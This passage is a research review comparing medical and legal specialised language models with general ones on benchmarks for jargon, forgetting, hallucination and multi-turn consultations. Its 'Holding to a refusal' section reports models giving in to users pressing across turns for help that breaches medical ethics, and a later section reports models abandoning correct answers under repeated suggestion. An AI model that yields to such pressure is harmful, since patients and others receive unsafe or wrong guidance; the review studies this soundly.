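The medical model did worse on both tests, but the difference in choosing definitions is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in recognising jargon is clearer. The models disagreed on 565 words, and the medical model called 563 of them jargon. For example, it treated "tablet" as jargon in a list of medicines and "addiction" as jargon in a patient's history. Of the 563 words, 196 were difficult terms that the general model missed, and 367 were ordinary words that the medical model wrongly flagged.

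The medical model was also overconfident, as its most confident answers were wrong more often than its stated probabilities implied. When it was wrong and the general model was right, it scored the wrong option 3.04 higher on average than the right one, which amounts to a probability of about 95%. In the reverse situation, the general model's average lead was 1.64, or about 84%. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, though, since GPT-4.1 identified fewer overconfident answers after the German medical training.

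Keng and Sun next looked inside the models. A Llama model's final scores are a sum of contributions from its attention heads, which bring in information from other words in the text, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately:

$$\text{scores} = \sum_j w_j\,(U C_j)$$

Here $C_j$ is the output of component $j$, $U$ converts it into scores for the possible answers, and the weight $w_j$ is normally 1. Each component's contribution can therefore serve as an answer on its own, which shows how much that component helps.

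In both models, the same four components chose definitions most accurately. Medical training seems to have left the knowledge largely in the same components but given more influence to components that favour the answer "jargon". When the researchers learned new values of $w_j$ from 1,200 examples, the medical model's accuracy at recognising jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, about halfway to the general model's score. The new values cut one attention head's influence to almost nothing. This method measures only direct contributions, so it could miss changes in how components affect one another.

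These results come from one pair of 8-billion-parameter models. Keng and Sun point out that UltraMedical's data and training procedure could explain the results, and their attempt to train a more controlled version did not produce a reliable model. They also used an automatic filter to identify jargon. The study is good evidence that a medically trained model can be worse with medical vocabulary, but it can't show how common this is. It is even weaker evidence about a model such as Baichuan-M3, which is nearly thirty times larger and was trained very differently.

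### New facts and hallucination

If developers follow Dorfner and colleagues' suggestion and train on material that is not freely available, the training data will contain many facts that are new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such facts on one of Google's PaLM 2 models. They asked the model each question many times with different prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

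The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and became less accurate on the test questions as it did so. The results fit a straight line, where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

If half of the training facts are new to the model, its predicted accuracy is about 40.6% when training stops after it has learned all the known facts and none of the new ones. If training continues until the model has learned the new facts too, accuracy falls to 36.4%.

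The model became worse at recalling even facts it had known very well. In one experiment, every training example contained a fact the model did not know. The model answered 95.6% of the questions about its best-known facts correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Most developers would use far fewer passes (the German medical study used two). Stopping early or removing the examples with unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

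Dang, Hu and colleagues later found that how the unknown facts are distributed matters more than how many there are (*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2025). They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, taught a small Qwen model some of these facts, and held back others to use as new facts in fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples about degree subjects, for example, were new, the model's accuracy on the degree subjects it had already learned fell by more than half. Mixing in known facts of the same type greatly reduced this loss, as did adding a few near the end of training.

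The new facts had reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question. A medical model trained on facts about an unfamiliar class of drugs might similarly give too little weight to which drug a patient mentions. This is speculative, but a developer could easily reduce the risk by including questions about familiar drugs in the training data.

Another option is to leave new facts out of the weights and supply documents instead. *MedMeta* (2026) tested this by having models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. Model judges rated the conclusions of MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma, higher than Gemma's when both worked from memory, but the ratings did not differ significantly when both had source material.

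### Legal training that preserved general scores

The German law study is the best evidence here that specialised training need not cause much forgetting. Bashir and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of questions. The simple set came from a single prompt that asked GPT-4 to turn a passage into questions and answers. For the graded set, a model wrote questions at four levels of difficulty, from what a provision means to situations that involve several provisions. A reviewing model then cut 31,777 examples to 23,905. Some of the results, as percentages correct, were:

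| Model and training | Civil Code, open questions | Legal web documents, open questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 39.2 | 43.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama, simple set | 37.6 | 35.4 | 67.4 |
| Llama, graded set | 59.2 | 55.4 | 67.1 |
| Gemma, original | 36.8 | 38.7 | 71.6 |
| Gemma, simple set | 46.6 | 41.8 | 71.6 |
| Gemma, graded set | 76.4 | 54.5 | 71.0 |

Training on the graded set doubled Gemma's score on the Civil Code and lowered its general knowledge score by only 0.6 points. Gemma then did slightly better on the Civil Code than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (74.7%), but GPT-5 remained far ahead on the legal web documents (77.2%).

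The training method, as well as the good data, may explain why so little was lost. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, and this limits how far the model can change. It is also unclear whether the grading or the filtering helped more, because only the graded set went through the reviewing model.

Training on the simple set made Llama worse at the law it was supposed to learn. Its score on the legal web documents fell by 7.6 points, but its MMLU score fell by only 0.7, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the damage.

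Jang and colleagues tested the common precaution of adding general text, using Mi:dm, a Korean model with 11.5 billion parameters. Mixing general and legal material gave better average results on legal tasks than legal material alone, both in continued pretraining and in fine-tuning. For the final model, they used about two general tokens for each legal one in pretraining and seven general examples for every three legal ones in fine-tuning. General data therefore seems to improve legal performance as well as protect unrelated skills, perhaps because drafting a complaint also requires ordinary writing and following instructions. They tested only one model, so the best proportions could differ for others.

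### Which harms developers can avoid

Most of the damage in these studies seems to come from poor training choices. Weak instruction following often results from starting with a base model or leaving out general examples. Language mixing badly affected one of the three German medical models, and early stopping prevented most of the harm from training on new facts. The habit of answering immediately is also avoidable, since Baichuan trained its models on interviews. A general model would probably develop the same habit if it were trained on exam questions.

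General examples can be hard to obtain because the companies that release open models often keep their chat training data private. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a way to reconstruct a substitute for this data. In its medical experiment, the training mixture was 83% general examples and 17% medical ones.

Specialisation itself probably weakens some of a model's general abilities. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that it was difficult to improve a finished model's medical ability through further pretraining without sacrificing general ability, and that changing the proportion of medical text or the learning rate did not seem a promising solution. The later M3 also seemed to lose some ability to use tools, even though Baichuan had trained its main skills separately.

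A specialised model will also tend to interpret text according to what is common in its field. If most of its training examples come from hospital notes, it is reasonable for it to treat an ambiguous word as a medical term. This helps when a doctor writes "discharge", but not when a patient uses the word about leaving the army. Better data can weaken this tendency, but removing it entirely would leave the model barely specialised.

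### Why stable exam scores are not enough

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up the German medical group published in November, tracked how models change during training. The researchers adapted eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and saved 18 versions of each along the way. They tested every version on medical exams and had GPT-5-mini compare its open-ended answers with the original model's.

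To measure how quickly each score improved, they fitted a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. If $x$ is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ the starting score, $A$ the final level and $\tau$ a constant that sets the speed, the curve is

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)(1 - e^{-x/\tau})$$

The score reaches 90% of its total gain when $x = \tau \ln 10$. The median for this point was 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. The judge's ratings of helpfulness and clarity levelled off early, while its ratings of factual accuracy kept improving. A model can therefore sound like a doctor while its factual accuracy is still improving. Only six models had curves clear enough to compare, so the difference in speed is a tendency rather than a firm result.

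*MedLLM* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a model with fewer than a billion parameters. Training on 1.26 billion tokens of medical text made the model better at predicting such text, roughly halving its perplexity, but its average score on knowledge tests barely changed, from 29.9% to 30.0%.

The follow-up found no catastrophic forgetting on general tests. After merging, all eight models matched or beat their original averages. But when Doll and colleagues tested them on 180 German HealthBench conversations, only two clearly improved. The Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all scored below their original versions, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored slightly below its original.

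These declines are weak evidence on their own, because the sample was small, most of the conversations were machine translations, and even the original 8-billion-parameter model scored only about 0.30. But training on the simple legal set also made Llama's open answers worse, and the larger German model did worse than its original version. Together, these results are a good reason not to treat stable exam scores as proof that a model still converses well. HealthBench also stops after one reply, so a model could have become worse at using a patient's answers to its own questions without scoring lower on any of these tests.

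## Medical conversations of several turns

A test that stops after one reply leaves out much of what a doctor does in a consultation. A doctor has to ask for facts the patient has not offered and remember the answers. The doctor should also revise the diagnosis when an important new fact emerges, but should usually keep a correct diagnosis when the patient makes a mistaken guess. For example, if a patient with a headache mentions a blood-thinning drug in the fifth message, bleeding becomes a more serious possibility, even if the patient then blames stress.

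Specialised models could lose more performance than general ones in conversations of several turns. Many were trained on complete questions paired with complete answers, and further training can make a model forget conversational skills. Baichuan-M3 and the first version of AMIE are exceptions. Both were trained with simulated patients and did well in patient interviews.

The answer also depends on how one measures a loss. If one model's accuracy falls from 60% to 30% and another's from 40% to 18%, the first loses more percentage points (30 against 22) but keeps a larger share of its original accuracy (50% against 45%).

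### Interviews with simulated patients

MedRoundsQA measures the loss directly by having models diagnose the same cases from the full record and by interview. Mohamed and colleagues took the cases from two sets of exam questions and from the New England Journal of Medicine. GPT-4o sorted each case into a record with 24 fields, such as when the symptoms began and whether the patient smokes, and three resident physicians corrected the records.

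DeepSeek-Chat played the patient. It could use only the record, and had to say it was unsure about anything missing from it. The model acting as doctor saw the examination findings at the start but had to ask for everything else. It could stop at any point within 20 turns and then gave a single diagnosis, which GPT-4o marked right or wrong. These are the results for the four medical models and six of the 11 general ones, as percentages correct:

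| Model | Type | Full record | Interview | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | general | 72.0 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 58% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | general | 60.3 | 36.4 | 23.9 | 60% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | medical | 60.6 | 35.9 | 24.8 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | general | 67.5 | 31.6 | 35.9 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | general | 63.0 | 28.8 | 34.2 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 63.5 | 24.7 | 38.8 | 39% |
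| UltraMedical 8B | medical | 50.0 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 44% |
| Ministral 3 8B | general | 36.3 | 19.9 | 16.4 | 55% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | medical | 48.0 | 19.9 | 28.1 | 41% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | medical | 45.0 | 16.8 | 28.2 | 37% |

On average, the medical models lost 27 points and kept 46% of their initial accuracy, while all 11 general models lost 30 points and kept 49%. The declines were similar, so the medical models' lower final accuracy was mainly due to their lower initial accuracy.

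The models compared are also poorly matched. Three of the medical models have 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3 generation of 2024, whereas Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 are much larger and date from 2026. GPT-4o is also old. The comparison did not include the base model of any medical model, so the results cannot show how medical training changed them.

The closest to a fair comparison is with Ministral 3, a newer general model with 8 billion parameters. When the models had the full record, UltraMedical beat Ministral by 14 points and OpenBioLLM beat it by 9. In interviews, UltraMedical's lead shrank to about two points and OpenBioLLM fell behind. Whatever extra medical knowledge these two models had, they could use little of it when they had to collect the facts themselves.

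HuatuoGPT-o1 is the exception and came third overall. All three small medical models belong to the Llama 3 family, yet their interview scores range from 16.8% to 35.9%, so the training method seems to matter a lot. HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained to reason on exam questions, and just over half of the MedRoundsQA cases come from exam question sets. Some of these cases may therefore have been in its training data, which would help it recognise them from a few details.

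HuatuoGPT-o1's third place is also uncertain. Mohamed and colleagues ran a second analysis with a limit of 12 turns, in which the model diagnosed 28% of the easy cases, 16% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy was below 28%. It ranked eleventh of the 15 models on easy cases. They report that only HuatuoGPT gained much from longer interviews. But it used an average of just ten of the 20 turns allowed, so it is surprising that a limit of 12 lowered its accuracy so much.

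Baichuan-M2 finished near the bottom even though it was trained with simulated patients, which should have helped. It also trailed Qwen3-VL, a general model of the same size, by 15 points on the full records, so poor interviewing cannot fully explain its low ranking. The test capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off Baichuan-M2's long reasoning.

The 12-turn analysis also gave results by medical specialty for five of the models. Neither UltraMedical nor HuatuoGPT-o1 came first in any of the 17 specialties. HuatuoGPT-o1 came closest in psychiatry, where it scored 34.4% against 37.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat. Some specialties had fewer than ten cases, and the three general models in this comparison are probably all far larger than 8 billion parameters. The results can therefore help someone choose among these five models, but they provide little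 evidence about the effect of specialisation.

### Why the interviews failed

Resident physicians did much better than any of the models. On 60 difficult cases with the same simulated patient, the physicians diagnosed 48% correctly in about seven turns, while five models averaged 27% in about 12 turns. Of the two medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1 got 15 cases right and a larger version of UltraMedical got 14. The three general models got between 15 and 19, so the medical and general models differed by only a few cases.

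Mohamed and colleagues read 943 failed interviews by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 40% of them, the model gave a hedged answer instead of a firm diagnosis. In 30%, the interview never included the few questions that would have settled the diagnosis. In one case, the patient was a confused 63-year-old man whose blood sodium was dangerously low. The model had the laboratory result from the start but spent all 20 turns on symptoms and habits, and never reached a diagnosis.

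Accuracy also depended on how the simulated patients talked. It was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated, although the medical facts were identical. In one heart failure case, a patient who talked about eating too much salt led the model towards stomach complaints. When the patient instead mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked whether they were breathless when lying down and reached the right diagnosis.

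These are all failures of general models, so poor interviewing is not limited to specialised ones. The error analysis included no medical models, which might fail differently.

### A newer test with hospital records

Medical models did better in a test with newer competitors. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 adults in intensive care. The model under test asks one question at a time, up to a fixed limit, then summarises the case, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. A model judge deducts points for specific faults, such as repeating a question. Some of the scores, out of 5, were:

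| Model | Type | Overall | Covering the facts | Handling unclear answers | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | general | 3.76 | 2.48 | 3.22 | 3.55 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | medical | 3.57 | 2.74 | 3.32 | 2.86 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | medical | 3.53 | 2.98 | 2.58 | 2.98 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | general | 3.51 | 2.85 | 2.61 | 3.04 |
| GPT-4o | general | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.78 | 2.69 |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 3.41 | 2.42 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
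| Qwen3 235B | general | 3.36 | 2.53 | 3.29 | 2.63 |

The three medical models averaged 3.50 overall, and the nine general models averaged 3.55. Baichuan-M2, one of the medical models, outscored general models many times its size. GPT-5.5 came first, with a clear lead in diagnosis.

GPT-5.5 seems to have gained that lead by making better use of the facts it collected. It did not ask better questions, and failed to ask about past medical history in 93% of consultations, compared with 62% for HuatuoGPT-o1. Nearly all the models moved on when the patient gave an uncertain answer, a serious fault that most showed in over 90% of cases.

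Doctors might rank the models differently from the model judge, which put MedGemma behind Claude 4.0 Sonnet and level with GPT-4o. Niu and colleagues had five medical experts review 120 consultations by these three models and Qwen3, and the experts rated MedGemma's highest. The test also has no version in which the models receive all the facts at once, so it measures how well each model conducts a consultation but not how much accuracy the model loses by having to conduct one.

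### Remembering earlier admissions

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests whether models can use the histories of patients with long illnesses, which no single interview covers. For the test, a language model turned the hospital records of 100 patients into conversations between doctor and patient, one for each admission. The average patient has about 30 admissions and 74,500 tokens of conversation.

The models under test read this history and answer short questions about it. Some questions depend on a single admission, while others require the model to connect several, for example to work out how a condition has progressed. A third of the questions have no answer in the history, and the model should say so. If $J$ is the percentage of answerable questions that a model gets right, and $A$ is the percentage of unanswerable ones that it declines, the overall score works out as

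$$\text{score} = \frac{2J + A}{3}$$

MedGemma 27B scored 38.2, the highest of the six medical models. It answered only 25.1% of the answerable questions correctly but declined 64.6% of the unanswerable ones. The other five medical models all scored below 33.3, the score a program would get by declining every question. On questions that connect several admissions, MedGemma 27B scored 32.9, slightly less than such a program.

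*MedLoCoMo* is especially useful because it includes MedGemma's general counterparts. The first two columns of scores cover answerable questions only:

| Model | One admission | Several admissions | Unanswerable questions declined | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4 | 39.9 | 90.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0 | 23.8 | 53.0 | 40.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.2 | 12.9 | 64.6 | 38.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 28.7 | 16.7 | 9.8 | 18.4 |
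| Gemma 3 4B | 21.4 | 15.9 | 0.7 | 12.6 |

When questions spanned several admissions, MedGemma 27B lost 24 points of accuracy and Gemma 3 27B lost 20. MedGemma 4B lost 12 and Gemma 3 4B lost between 5 and 6. MedGemma also kept a smaller share of its accuracy than Gemma 3 at both sizes. This is the best evidence here that a specialised model can lose more than its base model, although MedGemma 4B was still more accurate than Gemma 3 4B after the drop.

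The cause may be caution rather than forgetting. A model that often declines to answer will do well on unanswerable questions and badly on difficult answerable ones, as MedGemma 27B does. This caution is useful when a fact is missing, but it would be dangerous if a doctor received the answer that the history did not mention an allergy when it did.

The two models that fell furthest were general models that had started high. GPT-5.1 lost 48.5 points and Qwen3.5 27B lost 49.5, although GPT-5.1 still had the highest overall score. Memory software helped more than medical training did. Connecting Gemma 3 27B to an external store of notes from the conversations raised its overall score from 40.3 to 57.6. Much of that gain came from declining more unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones also rose, from 33.9% to 42.6%. A hospital product could therefore get better at retrieving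 information about patients without changing the model's weights.

### Revising a plan

*CLINICALMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can adjust their decisions as a hospital patient's condition changes. The English cases have about five stages each, and the Chinese cases have between three and four. At each stage, the model recommends tests, reassesses the patient and updates the treatment.

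Medical and general models had similar scores. HuatuoGPT-o1 7B averaged 47.8% in English and 43.4% in Chinese, compared with 46.9% and 42.0% for GPT-5-mini. A medical student averaged over 85% on a sample of cases in each language. Baichuan-M2 did much better than its base model, Qwen2.5 32B, in Chinese (45.5% against 38.4%) but slightly worse in English (45.1% against 46.0%).

The models did worse on later treatment decisions. In English, the overlap between Baichuan-M2's treatment plans and the correct ones fell from 9.4% at the first stage to 2.3% at later stages, while Qwen2.5 32B's fell from 11.7% to 6.4%. In Chinese, Baichuan-M2's overlap fell less than Qwen2.5's. Because the overlap was so low to begin with, neither result is strong evidence of which model revises its plans better.

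These figures come from a static version of the test, in which the model receives the correct earlier decisions before it makes the next one. The model's mistakes therefore cannot build up the way they could in a real hospital stay.

### Holding to a refusal

Sometimes a model should hold its position because the request itself is improper. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in three-turn Japanese conversations where the user presses for help that would breach medical ethics. Two language models scored every reply for safety from 1 to 10.

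The median score fell from about 9.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the third. The scores of the strongest commercial models hardly changed, and two versions of Claude stayed above 9 throughout. Several medical models, including HuatuoGPT-o1 7B, fell below 4 by the third turn. The medical models showed similar weaknesses in English tests, so the use of Japanese does not explain them.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built on. The 8-billion-parameter medical model scored 4.50 and its base model 5.60. At 32 billion parameters, the medical model scored 4.85 and its base model 6.40. Medical training seems to have made both models less safe, perhaps because the training examples contained few refusals.

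The comparison covers only one family of models, and it gives overall scores rather than showing how much they fall from one turn to the next. The base model, Qwen3 32B, already scored well below GPT-5, which scored between 8 and 9, so medical training accounts for only part of the gap between II-Medical and the best general models. The users in this comparison were also trying to cause harm, and a model that gives in to them might still keep a correct diagnosis when an ordinary patient questions it.

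### Holding to a correct answer

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, studied a gentler kind of pressure. They took multiple-choice medical questions and first offered the model only the right answer and one wrong answer. If the model chose correctly, they offered another wrong answer and asked it to stick or switch. They continued until the model switched or no wrong answers remained.

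Small chances of switching add up. A model that makes the right choice 95% of the time would make all four of four choices correctly in about 81% of cases ($0.95^4$).

The average accuracy of the study's 17 models on MedQA fell from 57.4% when they saw all the options at once to 41.0% when the options came one by one. All 17 were general models, so the study cannot show whether medical models are more prone to this drop.

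Three Qwen3 models account for over half of that fall. All three finished at about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets of questions, which is about what coin tosses would give over four choices ($0.5^4$) and three choices ($0.5^3$). A technical fault may explain this better than a willingness to be persuaded. Without these three models, the average fall on MedQA is about 7.5 points.

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points on the three sets of questions. It did worse when the researchers removed the right answer and it had to keep choosing "none of the above". It did so until the end of the conversation on 69.5% of MedQA questions and about 49% of the questions in each of the other two sets.

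Guo and colleagues describe this as a drop of 21 to 35 points. However, the size of the drop is uncertain because their table gives the same starting figures for this task as for ordinary accuracy, while the text describes different ones. The final figures are still worrying, since a strong general model accepted about half of the wrong suggestions on two of the three sets.

Newer models seem to be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The researchers used difficult cases from JAMA journals and gave each model a second suggestion after it had correctly rejected the first. GPT-5.2 accepted the second suggestion 93% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-4o, the figures were 94% and 53%.

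### Follow-up questions from real patients

*THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used questions people posted on a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals reply. It tested five general models on 238 threads. Each model answered each thread's questions in order, with its own earlier answers in context, and GPT-4o compared every answer with the professional's.

Even a strong general model that answers the first question well may not answer the third well. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third, a drop of 16.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped 25.0 points from 72.3. GPT-4o dropped 8.0 points, but it started at 58.2 and still finished well behind GPT-5.

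One possible explanation is that early mistakes mislead the model later. After a wrong answer, GPT-5's next answer was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. But some threads are difficult throughout, which would produce the same pattern.

Munnangi and Savage therefore repeated the test, replacing the models' earlier answers with the professionals' replies. If GPT-5's own mistakes had caused the decline, its score on the third question should have risen, but it fell to 50.0. Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are inherently harder, which probably explains most of the decline. However, the replacement also gave GPT-5 less text to work with, since the professionals' replies averaged 62 words and its own averaged 386.

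If later questions are harder for every model, a medical model's falling score is weak evidence against medical training unless its base model does better on the same questions. Munnangi and Savage excluded medical models, saying that these models often underperform in other studies and that services for patients rarely use them. That is reasonable in a study of what patients are likely to encounter, but it means that one of the few tests with real patients' questions cannot show whether medical models deserve their poor reputation.

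### Real people in the conversation

The forum patients were real, but they had written their follow-up questions to someone else and could not react to the models. Although the simulated patients could, they may not behave like real people. Mohamed and colleagues used three language models to play the patient in 100 cases, and GPT-4o's accuracy as the doctor stayed between 29% and 31%. This is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters little, but all three could differ from real patients in the same way.

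In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each situation should consider. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each group provided 600 responses.

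The percentages of cases in which each model named a relevant condition were:

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

Command R+ was the weakest model when it had the whole scenario and the strongest in conversation. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, but they show that a model's performance with the whole scenario is a poor guide to its performance in conversation. Bean and colleagues also found that scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models.

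Much of the loss occurred because the models did not have all the facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

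Participants also often left relevant conditions out of their final answers after the models had mentioned them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were relevant. Participants' own lists were hardly more accurate, so they could not reliably pick out the good suggestions. Bean and colleagues also found that participants chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without the models.

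Training on interviews might reduce the first loss, because a model that asks about missing symptoms gives people more chances to mention them. It would not necessarily reduce the second, which MedRoundsQA cannot detect because it scores the model's diagnosis and not what the patient understood. A simulated patient also answers every question, while a real person may ignore one or stop replying.

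In the Oxford trial, results with simulated participants were only weakly related to results with real people. Baichuan-M3's large lead over GPT-5.2 in interviewing simulated patients could therefore shrink or grow with real ones. The trial tested no specialised model, so it does not show which is more likely.

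## Legal consultations of several turns

A client usually knows what happened but not which parts of it matter in law. In one case, a Chinese farmer wants 4,500 yuan from a neighbour who took 500 bundles of cornstalks. The neighbour's sheep had earlier eaten the farmer's crops, the farmer had seized a sheep in return, and the two had signed a document after the police intervened. The farmer does not say what was in the document. If it gave the neighbour the cornstalks, the farmer would probably lose. Kimi-K2.5, a general model, replied that the farmer could "absolutely sue".

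The message comes from an experiment on how often people leave out such facts. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, retell 50 real civil cases. They read each case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The outcome of each case depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had marked the key fact for each.

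Law students included 86.6% of the key facts in their messages. Students without legal training included 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long. Of the 400 messages from students without legal training, 176 (44%) lacked at least one key fact, compared with 83 (21%) of the law students' messages.

Real clients have lived through their case, so they would probably forget less than someone who read about it for two minutes. They may also hide facts that embarrass them, which these students had no reason to do. The 68.1% is therefore only a rough guide to what real clients leave out. The difference between the groups is better evidence that legal training helps people see what matters, because both did the same memory task.

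The researchers then gave incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. The models said they needed more information in only 4% to 7% of their replies, and predicted a verdict in 34% to 41%. Another 27% to 35% of replies gave advice for each possible situation, a sensible way to handle a missing fact. The rest gave generic advice that ignored the gap. All three are general models, so mishandling missing facts, like poor interviewing of patients, is not limited to specialised models.

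### How DLawBench tests an interview

DLawBench, from June 2026, tests the whole consultation. A different team, also led by a researcher named Zhang, built it from 264 Chinese and 197 US federal cases in published court opinions. Legal annotators split each case into about 12 facts and wrote two versions of each fact, one giving what the client believes, in everyday language, and the other giving what the court found and why. The court had rejected or corrected the client's version of about 69% of the facts.

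In one case, a worker called Huang was injured at a factory and signed a 4,000 yuan settlement on leaving hospital. Huang thinks the agreement is invalid because the factory applied pressure. The court record supports a better argument, that the agreement was grossly unfair. The factory had applied for official recognition of the injury the day before Huang signed, without Huang's knowledge, and a later assessment found a disability that entitled Huang to far more. The appeal court revoked the agreement on this ground. To find this argument, a lawyer has to ask when Huang signed, who applied for recognition and when, and what the assessment found.

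The model acting as lawyer is given only the client's opening statement and the name of the country whose law applies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the client and is given only the client's version of the facts. The interview can last up to ten turns, and the lawyer model must then submit a memo analysing the case.

Each case runs four times, once each with a cooperative, a dependent, a withdrawn and an adversarial client. The dependent client is anxious and waits for guidance, while the withdrawn one gives short answers and avoids sensitive questions.

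Three judge models score the interview and the memo against the court record. A judge sits out when the lawyer model comes from its own company. The table shows the five measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the best model and the two lowest-ranked ones:

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5.5 | Olmo 3.1 32B | LegalOne-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage | facts that the memo mentions | 0.837 | 0.486 | 0.202 |
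| Inquiry | recommended questions that the model asked | 0.576 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| Fact resolution | facts that the memo treats as the court did | 0.583 | 0.196 | 0.102 |
| Issue resolution | legal points that the memo addresses | 0.541 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Fidelity | claims in the memo that have support | 0.934 | 0.618 | 0.268 |

LegalOne's score of 0.076 for legal reasoning, like GPT-5.5's 0.562, is the average of fact resolution and issue resolution.

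The grading seems sound, since legal experts agreed with the judges on 95.5% of 422 sampled decisions. The choice of clients is more questionable because annotators picked parties whose position the court had at least partly rejected, which favours a model that doubts whatever the client says. Such a model would do less well with ordinary clients, many of whom are right.

### Collecting facts without using them

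Gathering facts and reasoning from them are partly separate skills. Grok 4.1 Fast came fourth of the 26 models at gathering information but only fifteenth at legal reasoning. The two scores have a correlation of 0.94 across all the models, but this is partly because a memo cannot correctly analyse a fact it omits.

In a dispute over a bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but scored 0.1 for fact resolution and 0 for issue resolution. The client believed that the employer had underpaid the bonus by treating a deputy finance manager as an accountant. Claude accepted this theory and wrote a well-supported memo about underpaid wages and the change of job. It should first have established whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

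Kimi-K2.6 made a different mistake with a withdrawn client who complained about an online post accusing a family of child abuse. The client avoided saying whether the post had masked the child's face or whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi treated the accusation as false and the child as identifiable, then recommended claiming damages.

Models generally did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Adversarial clients caused less trouble, probably because a client who argues still reveals a good deal of information.

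### Why LegalOne's last place is hard to interpret

As expected from its Chinese training, LegalOne scored lower for legal reasoning on US cases (0.051) than on Chinese ones (0.101). But it also came last on the Chinese cases alone, where the next lowest model, Olmo 3.1 32B, scored 0.129. Unfamiliar law therefore explains only a small part of its poor result.

Size may explain much more, since even the two Olmo models that finished just above LegalOne have four times as many parameters. The table includes no general model with 8 billion parameters and no version of LegalOne's base model, so it cannot separate the effects of size, base model and legal training.

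The test's format may also have lowered LegalOne's scores. At every turn, the model must reply with a single object in JSON, a strict data format, containing either a question for the client or the memo. A failed or empty memo scores zero. If LegalOne often broke the format, all its memo scores would fall, including its fidelity score of 0.268, which is less than half of any other model's.

If LegalOne's finished memos were as well supported as those of Olmo 3.1 32B, they would be about 43% of the total (0.268/0.618). Their average legal reasoning score would then be about 0.18 (0.076/0.43), which is higher than either Olmo model's score. This is only an illustration, because LegalOne may instead have invented more of its claims, and the Olmo scores may include some failures.

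Zhang and colleagues conclude that legal specialisation alone is not enough for a model to handle interactive consultation well. Their result supports this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that legal training makes a model worse at it.

### Legal models against general models of similar size

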